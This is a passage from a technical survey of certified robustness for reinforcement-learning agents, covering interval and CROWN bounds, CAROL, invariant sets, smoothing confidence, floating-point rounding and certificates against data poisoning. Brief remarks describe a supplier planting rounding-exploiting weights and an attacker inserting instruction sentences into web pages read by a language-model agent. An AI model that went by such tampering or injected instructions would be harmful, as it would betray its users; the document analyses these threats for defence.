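Suppose the car now tries to stay in the middle of a lane. Its position x is its distance in metres to the left of the middle. At each step it corrects half of the distance that its sensor shows:

a = −0.5(x + e)

next x = x + a = 0.5x − 0.5e

where e is the sensor error, at most 0.1 m either way. If the car is within r of the middle, its next position is within 0.5r + 0.05. A car that starts in the middle therefore never gets more than 0.1 m away from it.

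For positions between −r and r, a program that keeps only intervals calculates that the action lies between −0.5(r + 0.1) and 0.5(r + 0.1). It then adds the two intervals, as if the car could be at the left edge of its range and steer further left. This gives a very different limit for the next position, 1.5r + 0.05.

| Step | True limit (m) | Limit from intervals (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
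| 2 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.097 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 332 |

If the car earns a point for each step that ends within 0.5 m of the middle, it always earns every point, but the intervals guarantee only the first four.

The intervals grow because the program does not account for the action's dependence on the state. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN for control, Li and colleagues put the policy and the dynamics into one graph of operations and bound the whole graph. A linear bound then contains x only once, with the correct coefficient of 0.5, and is exact for this car.

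Some looseness remains if the state has several components and the program stores the possible states as a box after each step. For example, a frictionless swing with position x and velocity v traces a circle in the (x, v) plane, given suitable units. If each step is an eighth of a cycle, it rotates every point by 45°. An upright square of possible states becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond is 1.41 times as wide as the square. After eight steps the true set is the original square again, but the box is 16 times as wide. Here the program could avoid the loss by also storing limits on x + v and x − v, which describe the diamond exactly.

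*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) lists this accumulated error as an open problem and suggests computing the set after n steps at once. This means bounding a single graph that contains n copies of the policy and the dynamics, with no boxes in between. But if CROWN runs a backward pass from every hidden neuron to the first step, doubling the number of steps takes about four times the computation. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the same trade-off between computation and tightness, and bounds one step at a time. IBP gains nothing from the larger graph, because it discards the dependencies between variables at every neuron.

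### CAROL

CAROL (Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning) applies this approach to robots whose dynamics the agent has to learn. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri present it in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* as the first method to certify whole-episode robustness for continuous states and actions. They described an earlier version in *Policy Optimization with Robustness Certificates* in January 2023.

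CAROL builds on model-based policy optimization (MBPO), an algorithm that trains a neural network to predict the next state and then trains the policy largely on simulated experience from that network. CAROL adds an abstract interpreter, a program that runs a calculation on sets of values (here, boxes) instead of single values.

To bound the return, the interpreter starts from one sampled state and repeats the following calculation for T steps:

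1. Widen the box of possible true states by the perturbation budget, which gives the box of possible observations.
2. Pass that box through the policy to get a box of actions.
3. Pass the box of true states and the box of actions through the learned model to get boxes for the next state and the reward.
4. Widen the results by ε_E, an allowance for the model's error.

The sum of the lowest rewards is the guaranteed return for that start, and the program averages this return over many starts. The learned model includes random noise, which the program draws once per run before finding the worst perturbations for that draw. The bound therefore holds even if the adversary can predict the environment's noise.

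The certificate is the list of boxes. Anyone who has the two networks can check that each box leads into the next.

As written, step 3 treats the state and the action as two separate boxes, so it loses the link between them, as the intervals for the car did. Yang and colleagues illustrate their method with a system where this doesn't loosen the bounds. The state starts at 1, the policy outputs whatever it observes, the next state is the state plus the action (plus noise that averages to zero), and the reward at each step is the state plus the action. With observation errors of up to 0.5, the interpreter bounds the expected return over two steps between 4 and 8. That range is exact, because a reading that is too low reduces every later state, action and reward, and nothing cancels. Intervals are loosest for good controllers, because their actions push against deviations.

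During training, CAROL compares the return of an undisturbed run in the model with the guaranteed return from the same state. The difference has to stay below a chosen limit Δ. Training minimizes

ordinary policy loss + λ × (undisturbed return − guaranteed return − Δ)

and raises the weight λ for as long as the difference exceeds Δ. In all the experiments this comparison covered only one step, so the training did not directly penalize bounds that widen over a long run. The interpreter used IBP during training and the tighter CROWN for the final certificates. Each training step took about twice as long as in ordinary MBPO.

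### Certified returns and scores under attack

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained for ℓ∞ budgets of 0.05 or 0.075 but computed the certificates at 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller. Tight bounds over many steps were too hard to get at the larger budgets.

Even at 1/255, the certificates cover only short runs. CAROL's guarantee was no longer good at 10 steps on Ant or at 20 on HalfCheetah, while a full episode in these tasks usually lasts up to 1,000 steps. CAROL guaranteed a higher reward per step than ordinary MBPO. To compare it with SA-PPO and RADIAL, which have no model of their own, Yang and colleagues trained five separate models on data from random policies and used them to certify every agent. CAROL again had the best guarantees. This is partly expected, since SA-PPO and RADIAL limit the effect of a perturbation on a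 single decision and were not trained for a high guaranteed return.

They also compared the guaranteed return with the return under the MAD attack from the same starting state. The two were close over the first steps, but the gap then grew. The bound may be getting looser, or MAD may be missing the worst case, as it did on Hopper in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

The scores under MAD are for agents trained with the larger budgets, and each comes from 100 full episodes. Every cell gives the undisturbed score, then the attacked score.

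| Robot (budget) | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Ant (0.05) | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah (0.075) | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,686 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |

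CAROL greatly improves on MBPO on Ant and HalfCheetah, where the attack lowers MBPO's score by 90% and 70%. Compared with SA-PPO, CAROL does better on HalfCheetah, worse on Walker2d, and about the same on Hopper and Ant, where their attacked scores differ by less than one standard deviation. None of the attacked scores is certified, because the budgets are too large and the episodes too long.

### The error of the learned model

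The boxes prove something about the learned model, and a theorem connects them to the real environment. It assumes that the model's prediction is within ε_E of the true next state with probability at least 1 − δ_E, for any state and action. If R̂ is the average bound over N sampled runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true worst-case expected return is at least

R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)^T) C

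where Var is the variance of the bound between runs.

The published charts show R̂ before either deduction. They average over 25 starting states, so the first deduction is 0.89 standard deviations at 95% confidence. The second can be much larger. Yang and colleagues set 1 − δ_E to 0.9, which makes the factor multiplying C 0.65 after 10 steps and 0.88 after 20.

C limits how much return can be lost when the model is wrong by more than ε_E:

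C = L_r(1 + L_π) d_E × (k^T + (1 − k)T − 1)/(1 − k)², with k = L_E L_π

Here d_E is the model's largest error, and L_r, L_π and L_E are Lipschitz constants of the reward, the policy and the model. For T = 10, the last factor is 45 if k is close to 1 and 1,013 if k is 2.

The proof leaves out the direct effect of one state on the next, so the formula appears to make k too small. For a policy that always takes the same action, L_π and k are both 0, which implies that an error in the predicted state disappears after one step. But if the car always drives straight ahead and the model omits a sideways drift of 1 cm per step, the prediction is 10 cm off after ten steps. Using L_E(1 + L_π) for k would include the missing effect but make C larger. For the lane-keeping car, k would then be 1.5, the same growth per step as with the intervals.

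Nobody can measure the model's error at every state and action, so Yang and colleagues estimated ε_E from runs of random policies. A trained robot runs at speeds that a random policy rarely reaches, and the model may be less accurate there. The confidence level accounts for the sampling of runs but not for this difference between random and trained policies. When Yang and colleagues set ε_E to zero, the guaranteed returns rose and Walker2d kept a reasonable guarantee over longer runs, but the comparison between methods hardly changed. The allowance for model error is therefore not the main reason CAROL's guarantees are better than the others'.

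### Sets that the system never leaves

A set of states is forward-invariant if every state in it leads to another state in it. If all of those states are safe, proving this for a single step shows, without a long calculation, that a system starting in the set stays safe at every later step, by induction. With sensor errors, the proof has to cover every observation within the budget.

For the lane-keeping car, the positions within r of the middle form such a set if 0.5r + 0.05 ≤ r, which is true for any r of at least 0.1 m. If the car earns a point for each step that ends within 0.5 m of the middle, the set with r = 0.5 guarantees that it earns every point for as long as it drives. From this set, the car's next position is within 0.3 m of the middle, so the proof succeeds even if the bound is up to 0.2 m too wide on each side. The excess doesn't accumulate, because the next step starts from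 the same set again. The interval method still fails, because its bound, 1.5r + 0.05, is always larger than r.

A box is rarely invariant when the state includes a speed. A pendulum at the right-hand edge of its box that is still moving right will leave the box, even if the controller is already pulling it back. Li and colleagues therefore describe the set with a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. The set contains all states in a box for which V is below some level ρ. The verifier can only search whole boxes, so it checks that every state x in the box meets at least one of two conditions:

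- V(x) ≥ ρ, so that x is outside the set
- the next state is in the box, and its V is at most (1 − κ)V(x), for a fixed κ above zero

If the check succeeds, the system stays in the set and also approaches the target.

Suppose a disturbance w adds at most ψ(w) to V in one step, and ψ(w) never exceeds v. The next V is then at most (1 − κ)V(x) + v, which stays within ρ if v/κ ≤ ρ. The theorem also covers sensor error if w is the error in the policy's input. For the car, with V = |x|, κ is 0.5 and v is 0.05, so the smallest possible ρ is 0.1 m, which matches the direct calculation. For systems in continuous time, the tutorial also describes barrier functions, which are positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The proof requires such a function to fall more and more slowly as the system nears the edge.

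One must first find V, often by training it together with the controller. Li and colleagues report that, on a two-dimensional quadrotor, certified training produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained only on counterexamples. The tutorial's worked stability example is a smaller system, an oscillator with two state variables.

Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, look for invariant sets when the controller is already fixed, as it is for a regulator approving a vendor's product. They train an invertible neural network, which maps each state to a point in a new space and back again without loss. Training adjusts this mapping until a cube in the new space appears invariant. They then use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that one step of the system maps the cube into itself. If the proof succeeds, the states that correspond to the cube form an invariant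 set of the original system, usually with curved edges.

The method found a proven set for all 45 controllers trained with reinforcement learning. The aircraft in the last row is a simplified model of vertical take-off and landing in two dimensions. The preferred volume comes from ranges that domain experts chose for each state variable.

| System | State variables | Controllers | Neurons per controller | Volume of the proven set, as a share of the preferred volume |
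|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 | 128 | 52–73% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 20 | 128 | 3.7–150% |
| Aircraft | 6 | 5 | 24 | 0.016–0.025% |

Song and colleagues froze the controller and tested an existing method that normally trains V and the controller together. The method found no sets, but the comparison is weak because it was designed to adjust the controller.

The aircraft's sets cover few starting states. In five of the six state variables, the typical set extends over at least half of the preferred range, but it fills only about 0.3% of the smallest box around it because the variables can vary this much only in particular combinations.

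These 45 proofs assume that the controller reads the true state exactly, so they don't certify behaviour under perturbed observations. Including sensor errors would double the number of inputs the verifier must search, from 6 to 12 for the aircraft. It would also require a margin at the edge of the set. Song and colleagues trained for a margin of only 0.5% of the cube's half-width, so many of the proofs might fail with even a small sensor error.

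### Long runs against large systems

CAROL handles larger systems than Song and colleagues do, but much shorter runs. Hopper has 11 state variables and the other three robots have more, while their largest system has 6. Invariance proofs get harder with every variable because the verifier may have to split the whole set into small boxes. Cutting each variable's range into 16 pieces gives 17 million boxes for 6 variables and about 18 trillion for 11. CAROL avoids this by starting each calculation from a single state, but its guarantee then covers only the sampled starts and, through the theorem, their average.

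The invariance proofs also require more knowledge of the dynamics. Song and colleagues use the simulator's own equations, whereas CAROL learns its model from data. A learned model could be used in an invariance proof if its error is treated as another disturbance. With a model error of up to 0.05 m per step, the smallest invariant set for the lane-keeping car grows from 0.1 m to 0.2 m either side of the middle. But the error has to stay within its limit at every step. If it does so with an independent probability of 0.9 at each step, the probability that it does so for ten steps in a row is only 35%.

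For a policy that acts on camera images, either approach would also need a model of what the camera shows in each state. According to *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, these methods need realistic models of such sensors before they can be used on real safety-critical systems.

Invariance also suits tasks with one target state better than tasks that require constant motion. The pendulum, the cart-pole and the aircraft all have to stay near one target state, so staying in a small set around it amounts to success. A running robot passes through a cycle of postures, and its invariant set has to contain all of them. If the set also contains states in which the robot stands still, invariance can guarantee that the robot won't fall, but it guarantees almost none of the reward for moving forward.

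## What a certificate leaves open

Suppose the car always goes straight, whatever its sensor shows. It would hit the wall at the first bend, but no action certificate would reveal this. False readings can't change its command, so its true radius is infinite at every state, an exact verifier would give it an action certification rate of 1 at any budget, and its steering has an ADIV of 0.

Some trained agents may come close to ignoring their observations. In Freeway the player moves a chicken across a busy road, and an agent that only holds "up" still gets across fairly often. Sun and colleagues report a normalized average of 0.218 over three games for a smoothed WocaR agent, at every PGD budget from 0.02 to 0.05. An agent that scores 22.2 on Freeway and gets the minimum score on Pong and RoadRunner would have this average, and their smoothed RADIAL agent also scored 22.2 on Freeway at every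 budget. Two differently trained agents with the same score under every attack may well have stopped reacting to the traffic, though the scores alone aren't proof.

A return certificate exposes such a policy if the policy's return is low. But the certificate relies on the reward function that the developers wrote. If the car earns a point for every step on which it doesn't touch the wall, it can have a guaranteed return of 100 out of 100 and still hit a cyclist.

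### States that nobody checked

Developers usually compute action certificates at the states an agent visits in sampled episodes, such as the 50 episodes per game for SA-DQN. If they certify the car on 50 drives along a dry road, the certificates don't cover a wet road, where reflections produce images the camera never recorded on those drives.

The conclusion is only statistical, even for new drives under the same conditions. Suppose the program certifies every step of all 50 drives. If a share q of all possible drives contained an uncertified step, the chance of picking 50 without one would be (1 − q)^50. This chance falls to 5% at q = 5.8%, so with 95% confidence, at most about one new drive in 17 contains an uncertified step. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 fully certified drives.

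The car could instead compute a certificate at each reading while it drives, and brake whenever the check fails. This covers every state the car encounters, because the true distance always lies within the sensor error of the reading. One pass of IBP is fast enough for this, but smoothing with thousands of copies may not be. But an adversary can look for readings at which the check fails and so make the car brake.

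### Changes to the policy

A developer who switches off a smoothed policy's noise to save computation loses the guarantee, because the certificate doesn't cover the base policy.

The certified policy also includes its preprocessing. Robot policies often divide each state variable by a standard deviation estimated during training. If the software keeps updating that estimate after certification and it falls from 1.0 to 0.5, a sensor error that used to count as 0.05 now counts as 0.1, which exceeds a budget of 0.05 even though the weights haven't changed.

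### Changes outside the norm ball

Turning a single pixel from black to white changes it by 1, which is 255 times an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. The change has an ℓ2 length of 1, almost nine times the largest radius that Sun and colleagues could certify on Pong or Freeway with 100 copies. A white sticker covering 5 × 5 black pixels has an ℓ2 length of 5.

Slight camera movements also cause large ℓ2 changes. If a 100-pixel border between a black and a white area shifts sideways by one pixel, 100 pixels change completely, and the change has an ℓ2 length of 10. Rotating the image has a similar effect along every sharp edge. A verifier could take the angle of rotation as its input and include the rotation in the calculation it bounds, but that would be a new proof about a different set of images.

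Lower friction doesn't alter the observation at all. The action certificate remains true, and the car steers exactly as it did before, but now it slides off the road. (A return certificate can fail in the same way, and it may also depend on limits on the model's error, or on an adversary that can't predict the agent's noise.)

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, study attacks that change the environment, which the agent still observes correctly. They test agents in Overcooked, a game about making and serving soup. Before the game starts, an attacker puts an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot. The attacker can make only a limited number of these changes, and the altered kitchen must be reachable through play from the standard start. The changes greatly reduced the rewards of common agents.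 Training the agent on altered kitchens, Wang and Liu's defence, helped considerably but doesn't provide a certificate.

Certifying Wang and Liu's agent would require a lower bound on its return over all the allowed kitchens. Certifying that its action stays the same would be wrong, because some changes to the kitchen call for a different action. If an onion occupies the counter where the agent would otherwise put a dish, it should do something else. Wang and Liu avoid forcing the agent to act exactly as it does in the normal kitchen, because it might then learn to ignore the changes.

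### Confidence over a whole episode

The sampling errors in smoothing certificates add up over an episode. Each step's radius needs two confidence limits, so a 2,500-step episode needs 5,000. If each limit had a 5% chance of being wrong, as Sun and colleagues allow, about 250 would be wrong on average, and the chance that all 5,000 hold would be about 10^−111 if the errors were independent.

For 95% confidence in the whole episode, it is enough that the error probabilities of all the limits add up to at most 0.05. This is true whether or not the errors are independent. Each limit then gets

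α = 0.05 / 5,000 = 0.00001

and with 100 copies the Hoeffding correction grows from 0.122 to

√(ln 100,000 / 200) ≈ 0.240

A unanimous vote now shows only that the leading action has a probability of at least 0.760. Since Φ⁻¹(0.760) ≈ 0.71, the largest certifiable radius falls from 1.16σ to 0.71σ. Split votes are affected more. With two actions, the leading one now needs 74 of the 100 votes for any certificate, up from 63.

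| Copies per step | Method | Largest radius, α = 0.05 for each limit | Largest radius, 95% for the whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Hoeffding | 1.16σ | 0.71σ |
| 100 | Exact binomial | 1.89σ | 1.23σ |
| 10,000 | Hoeffding | 2.25σ | 1.98σ |
| 10,000 | Exact binomial | 3.43σ | 3.05σ |

On RoadRunner, where σ is 0.05, the limit of 0.71σ gives a radius of 0.035. The best S-DQN agent's published average radius is 0.0576, which is above that limit and so can't hold jointly under Hoeffding's inequality with 100 copies.

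The exact binomial calculation largely fixes this. For a unanimous vote of 100 copies, it certifies 1.23σ with joint confidence, more than the 1.16σ that Sun and colleagues certified for a single step. For a vote of 99 to 1, both calculations give about 1.11σ. The published radii at nearly unanimous states are much safer than the nominal 5% suggests, and this could be proved with a different calculation on the same votes. The radii would have to shrink at states with more divided votes.

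The same problem affects action ranges for continuous control. Hopper has six limits per step, or 6,000 over 1,000 steps. With 100 copies, σ = 0.2 and 95% joint confidence, no finite range is possible for budgets above 0.24, so the largest of the three budgets in ADIV, 0.3, would have no finite range.

A longer period of use requires an even smaller α. For 1,000 episodes of 2,500 steps, the largest radius from 100 copies is 0.51σ with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.96σ with the exact calculation. Bounds computed from the weights avoid this problem, but they are guaranteed only if the arithmetic is exact.

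### Rounding

The car's computer doesn't use exact arithmetic. It typically stores numbers in 32-bit floating-point form, which keeps about seven significant digits. Suppose the policy network contains the calculation

ReLU(s + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

where s is the distance to the wall in metres. In exact arithmetic, the result is s. But between 16,777,216 and twice that number, the 32-bit format contains only even whole numbers. At a reading of 0.9 m the sum rounds down and the result is 0. At 1.1 m it rounds up and the result is 2. An exact proof would guarantee that the result changes by 0.2 between these two readings, but on the car's computer it changes by 2.

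Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but a dishonest supplier could insert them. George and colleagues cite work from 2020 that exploited numerical error to refute robustness claims about verified networks. In an ordinary network the errors are much smaller. Near a Q-value of 20, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are only about 0.000002 apart, so rounding is unlikely to overturn a certified margin of 0.4, though it can overturn one of 0.000001. The verifier usually computes its bounds in floating-point arithmetic too, so the proof can also contain rounding errors.

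George and colleagues built TorchLean, which runs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Developers usually convert a trained network to another file format before verifying it. The conversion can change details such as how the network pads the edges of an image, in which case the certificate applies to a slightly different network. TorchLean runs and verifies the network from a single definition. It also includes a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, with proofs that its intervals for basic operations contain the exact result.

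An external verifier such as α,β-CROWN can search for a bound, and Lean then checks the result. Users therefore have to trust the smaller program that checks the bound rather than the large one that found it. They also have to trust the graphics processor, because Lean's proofs don't cover its code. George and colleagues explicitly assume that this code agrees with the formal definition.

So far, this care has meant looser bounds and slower computation. On 30 properties of handwritten-digit classifiers, the checked version of IBP proved none and the checked versions of CROWN proved 6. An external α-CROWN program found bounds for 13, which count as TorchLean results only after Lean has checked them. Even the checked runs used fast floating-point arithmetic instead of the bit-by-bit model. For one training step of a controller, the bit-by-bit model took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015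 seconds in ordinary Python. TorchLean also defines decision processes and returns and includes tools for running PPO agents, but its worked proofs concern classifiers, a controller and networks that solve physics equations.

### Certificates for other threats

Some researchers have certified agents against changes to something besides the observation. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) extends its bound on the expected return to cover an adversary that can replace a limited number of the smoothed policy's actions. This would cover a car whose steering command is corrupted a few times per drive before it reaches the wheels.

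Several certificates concern the training data. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recorded episodes without acting in the environment, so anyone who can alter the recordings can influence the agent. This is called poisoning. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies that an agent would choose the same action at a given state even if an adversary had changed a limited number of recorded episodes. The method divides the recordings into, for example, 50 groups, trains a separate policy on each group and lets the 50 policies vote on every action. A fixed rule assigns each episode to a group based on its content alone, so adding or removing one episode affects only one policy.

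Each corrupted policy can take one vote from the leading action and give it to the runner-up, so adding or removing K episodes can't change the result if the leading action is ahead by more than 2K votes. With a vote of 40 to 10, the action is safe against 14 such changes. Replacing an episode counts as two changes, because it removes one and adds another. Even a unanimous vote is safe against only about 25 changes, however large the dataset is.

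COPA also bounds the return from below, with a tree search like the one for perturbed observations. It assumes a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the tree grows so fast the search covered only 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout. Full episodes of these games have 2,000 and 600 steps.

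Liu and colleagues avoid the tree by adding noise to the training updates. They use differential privacy, a method for limiting how much any one record can influence the outcome of a calculation. If an adversary changes at most r recorded episodes, an outcome that had probability P then has a probability of at most e^η P + δ, where η and δ depend on r and on the amount of noise. For returns between 0 and b, this implies

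expected return after poisoning ≥ e^(−η) × (expected return before − bδ)

If δ is negligible and η is below 0.69, the agent keeps at least half its expected return. The bound also applies to random environments and continuous actions. Liu and colleagues derive a second version of the bound from another measure of privacy, and this version gave better guarantees in all their experiments.

The comparison of the two methods used DQN agents, with 50 groups for COPA. The last column shows how many changed episodes an action could tolerate, averaged over the states visited.

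| Game | Training | Score with clean data | Changed episodes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Ordinary | 20.1 | |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Differential privacy | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Breakout | Ordinary | 385.4 | |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Differential privacy | 320.8 | 7.6 |

At a similar score, the newer method tolerates almost six times as many changes on Freeway, but only slightly more on Breakout. It also guarantees at least half the expected return on Freeway when up to 7.17% of the dataset's episodes (about 70 of 976) are changed. Liu and colleagues compare this with 0.008% for COPA. But 0.008% of 976 is less than a tenth of an episode, so the two percentages seem to refer to datasets of different sizes.

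The return guarantee applies to an average over the random noise in training as well as over episodes, so a single trained policy may perform worse than the guaranteed average. Wu and colleagues warn users not to trust COPA's guarantee if an attacker can change many episodes or the training algorithm. Neither poisoning certificate covers false sensor readings after deployment.

*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) certifies the agents' actions at each state and uses a tree search to find a lower bound on the team's total reward. More agents mean more limits that can fail, so the method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of issued certificates that are wrong. At a rate of 5%, if 100 actions are certified, the expected number of wrong certificates is at most five. This is a weaker guarantee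 than 95% confidence that all 100 are right.

### The size of the certified policies

The certified policies are small, ranging from Song and colleagues' controllers with 24 neurons to Atari networks with about 1.7 million parameters. None of the certificates described so far, including those from 2026, covers an agent built on a large language model.

Smoothing could be applied to a large model, though running the model 100 times for every decision would take a lot of compute. Choosing the set of perturbations is harder. If an agent reads web pages, an attacker can add a whole sentence of instructions to the text it observes. A small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball around the original input doesn't cover that change, so a useful certificate would need a different definition of the allowed inputs.

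## Comparing the tightness of bounds across methods

A certified range of actions can be wide because the policy reacts strongly to small errors or because the method overestimates that reaction. Comparing two methods requires separating these causes and making sure that both certificates cover the same errors, since published certificates often cover different ones.

### Sensitivity and slack

Let W be the certified width of one output at one state, and T the true width. T is the policy's sensitivity, and W − T is the slack, the width that the method adds. Retraining the policy can reduce both, but a better method can reduce only the slack.

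T is usually unknown, but attacks give a lower bound on it. A tester attacks each output twice, once to raise it and once to lower it, and records the distance A between the two results. Since A ≤ T ≤ W, the slack is at most W − A.

Suppose two policies both have a certified width of 0.8. Attacks move the first policy's action over a range of 0.2 and the second's over a range of 0.7. The second policy's slack is at most 0.1, so no method could narrow its range by more than an eighth. The first policy's slack could be anything from 0 to 0.6. It may be a steady policy with a loose bound, or the attack may have missed a weakness, in which case even a perfect method would return 0.8. (The Pong agent that Zhang and colleagues trained against PGD, with a perfect score under attack and no certified actions, is a similar case.)

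A second bounding method can prove that the first bound has slack. If the second method gives the first policy a width of 0.5 for the same state and budget, the original bound had a slack of at least 0.3, regardless of the attack results. Bounds from two methods can also be combined. If one method proves that the action lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and another proves that it lies between 0.3 and 1.0, the action must lie between 0.3 and 0.9. For small networks, a complete verifier can sometimes compute T exactly.

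For discrete actions, the true limit lies between the certified radius and the size of the smallest perturbation known to change the action. If the car has a certified radius of 0.3 m and an attack changes its command with an error of 0.55 m, the true limit is at most about 1.8 times the certified radius. Sun and colleagues published average certified radii and scores under attack, but not the smallest successful perturbation at each state, so it is unknown how far their radii fall below the true limits.

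### The same number in two norms

Atari agents typically see images of 84 by 84 pixels, which is 7,056 numbers. Changing all of them by 1/255 is the longest change that an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 allows, and its ℓ2 length is

√7,056 / 255 = 84/255 ≈ 0.33

The smallest ℓ2 ball that contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255 has a radius of 0.33. The largest ℓ2 ball inside that ℓ∞ ball has a radius of 1/255, or about 0.004, because an ℓ2 adversary can change a single pixel by the full radius.

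The best S-DQN agent's average certified radius on Pong, 0.1044, lies between these two values. It covers a change of one grey level in any 708 pixels, but not in all 7,056. It also covers a change of 26 grey levels in a single pixel, which a certificate at 1/255 does not, so neither guarantee implies the other.

Many Atari agents receive the last four frames together so that they can see movement. The observation then has 28,224 numbers, and the ℓ2 ball needed to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 has a radius of 0.66, compared with 0.33 for a single frame. With stacked frames, the bound also depends on how often the adversary may change each frame. Mu and colleagues, following Kumar and colleagues, let the adversary perturb a frame only when it first appears. The error stays in the stack for four steps but counts against the budget only once. If the budget applied to each stacked observation instead,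 the same error would count four times, which would double its ℓ2 length. Anyone comparing bounds has to state which convention they use.

With σ = 0.1 and 10,000 copies, smoothing can barely certify an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 on a single frame. The exact binomial bound gives a radius of 0.343 for a unanimous vote and 0.331 with one dissenting vote, but two dissenting votes make the radius too small. The 10,000-pixel image in earlier examples needs a radius of 0.39, which is out of reach at this noise level. A stack of four frames would need a σ of at least 0.19. In tests by Sun and colleagues, their ordinary S-DQN agent scored lower at higher σ even without an attack. Between σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.15, its score fell from 20.4 to 18.8 on Pong and from 34.0 to 26.4 on Freeway. On RoadRunner, it fell from 47,500 at σ = 0.05 to about 16,900 at σ = 0.15.

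How much a bound loosens when converted between norms depends on which inputs affect the policy's output. The table gives the factor by which the converted bound exceeds the true width for a policy whose output is a weighted sum of the 7,056 pixels.

| Pixels that affect the output | ℓ2 bound used for an ℓ∞ budget | ℓ∞ bound used for an ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 1 | 84 |
| 100, equally | 8.4 | 10 |
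| One | 84 | 1 |

The two factors multiply to 84 in these cases, so a conversion that barely loosens the bound in one direction loosens it greatly in the other. In a game where the agent's decision depends on a small ball and a paddle, converting in either direction loosens the bound a lot.

Robots have fewer inputs, so converting an ℓ∞ budget to an ℓ2 radius multiplies it by a much smaller factor. Hopper has 11 state variables and Walker2d has 17, so the factor falls from 84 to 3.3 and 4.1. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.075 fits into an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.25 on Hopper and 0.31 on Walker2d. Both are below 0.38, the limit for action ranges from 100 copies at σ = 0.2. Ant has 111 state variables and needs a radius of 0.79, well above that limit. CROWN can bound an ℓ2 ball directly, so a comparison can avoid conversion by giving both methods the same ℓ2 ball.

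### One step or a whole episode

Sun and colleagues also publish a return certificate for their best S-DQN agent on Pong. It guarantees a median score of at least 18 out of 21 for an ℓ2 budget of 0.005 at each of 2,500 steps. That is the largest budget in their table, and 1,000 sampled episodes cannot give a valid guarantee for the median above about 0.0055 per step. The certified radius for a single action is about 20 times larger than either budget.

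That factor of 20 does not make the return certificate 20 times weaker, because the certificate holds however the adversary divides the total perturbation among steps. A budget of 0.005 per step adds up to an ℓ2 total of 0.005 × √2,500 = 0.25. The certificate therefore covers a single perturbation of 0.25, more than twice the action's certified radius, or up to five perturbations of 0.1044 each.

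| Certificate | Largest ℓ2 change at one step | Largest ℓ2 total over 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged action, if every step had a radius of 0.1044 | 0.10 | 5.2 |
| Median return, at 0.005 per step | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Unchanged action at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, single frames | 0.33 | 16.5 |

The rows cover different attacks. In the first row, the adversary can put the whole change into one pixel, but the change cannot exceed 0.1044 at any step. In the last row, the adversary can reach the stated lengths only by changing every pixel by the same amount. The first row is also hypothetical, because 0.1044 is an average over steps, and a single step with a smaller radius could let the adversary change the course of the game.

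A guarantee that no action changes protects the agent's whole score, whereas a guaranteed median of 18 allows half of all episodes to score lower. The two S-DQN certificates also cover different policies, one with voting and one without.

Ignoring such differences can make a valid certificate look false. On Walker, the S-PPO agent trained with SGLD has a guaranteed median return of 4,420, yet the strongest attack brought its score down to 4,026. If both figures referred to the same threat, the attack would have disproved the certificate. But the certificate allows an ℓ2 change of 0.01 per step, while the attack's ℓ∞ budget of 0.075 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 0.31. (The attack result is also an average, and the attacked agent acts on the median of 100 copies.)

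### What else has to match

A higher certified return may come from a better policy instead of a tighter bound. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to DQN training that is meant to enlarge the certified radius, and reports up to twice the certified expected return of its baselines. It certifies the result with the method of Kumar and colleagues, using one ℓ2 budget for the whole episode, so the gain comes from training a different policy and the bound is no tighter.

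Results also vary between training runs. Sun and colleagues trained each PPO agent 15 times and chose a median agent by its undisturbed score and its scores under two attacks, not by ADIV. If the published ADIV values describe these agents, the small difference on Hopper between the two most stable agents (0.656 and 0.778) may be due to chance.

Input scaling can change a radius by a large factor. An ℓ2 radius of 0.1 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1 becomes 25.5 on pixels scaled from 0 to 255. For robots, the same ε can correspond to different physical errors in two implementations that normalize the variables differently.

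The method for handling sampling error matters as much as the number of samples. Wang and colleagues lower the estimated probability of reaching any given return by

√(ln(2/α) / (2m))

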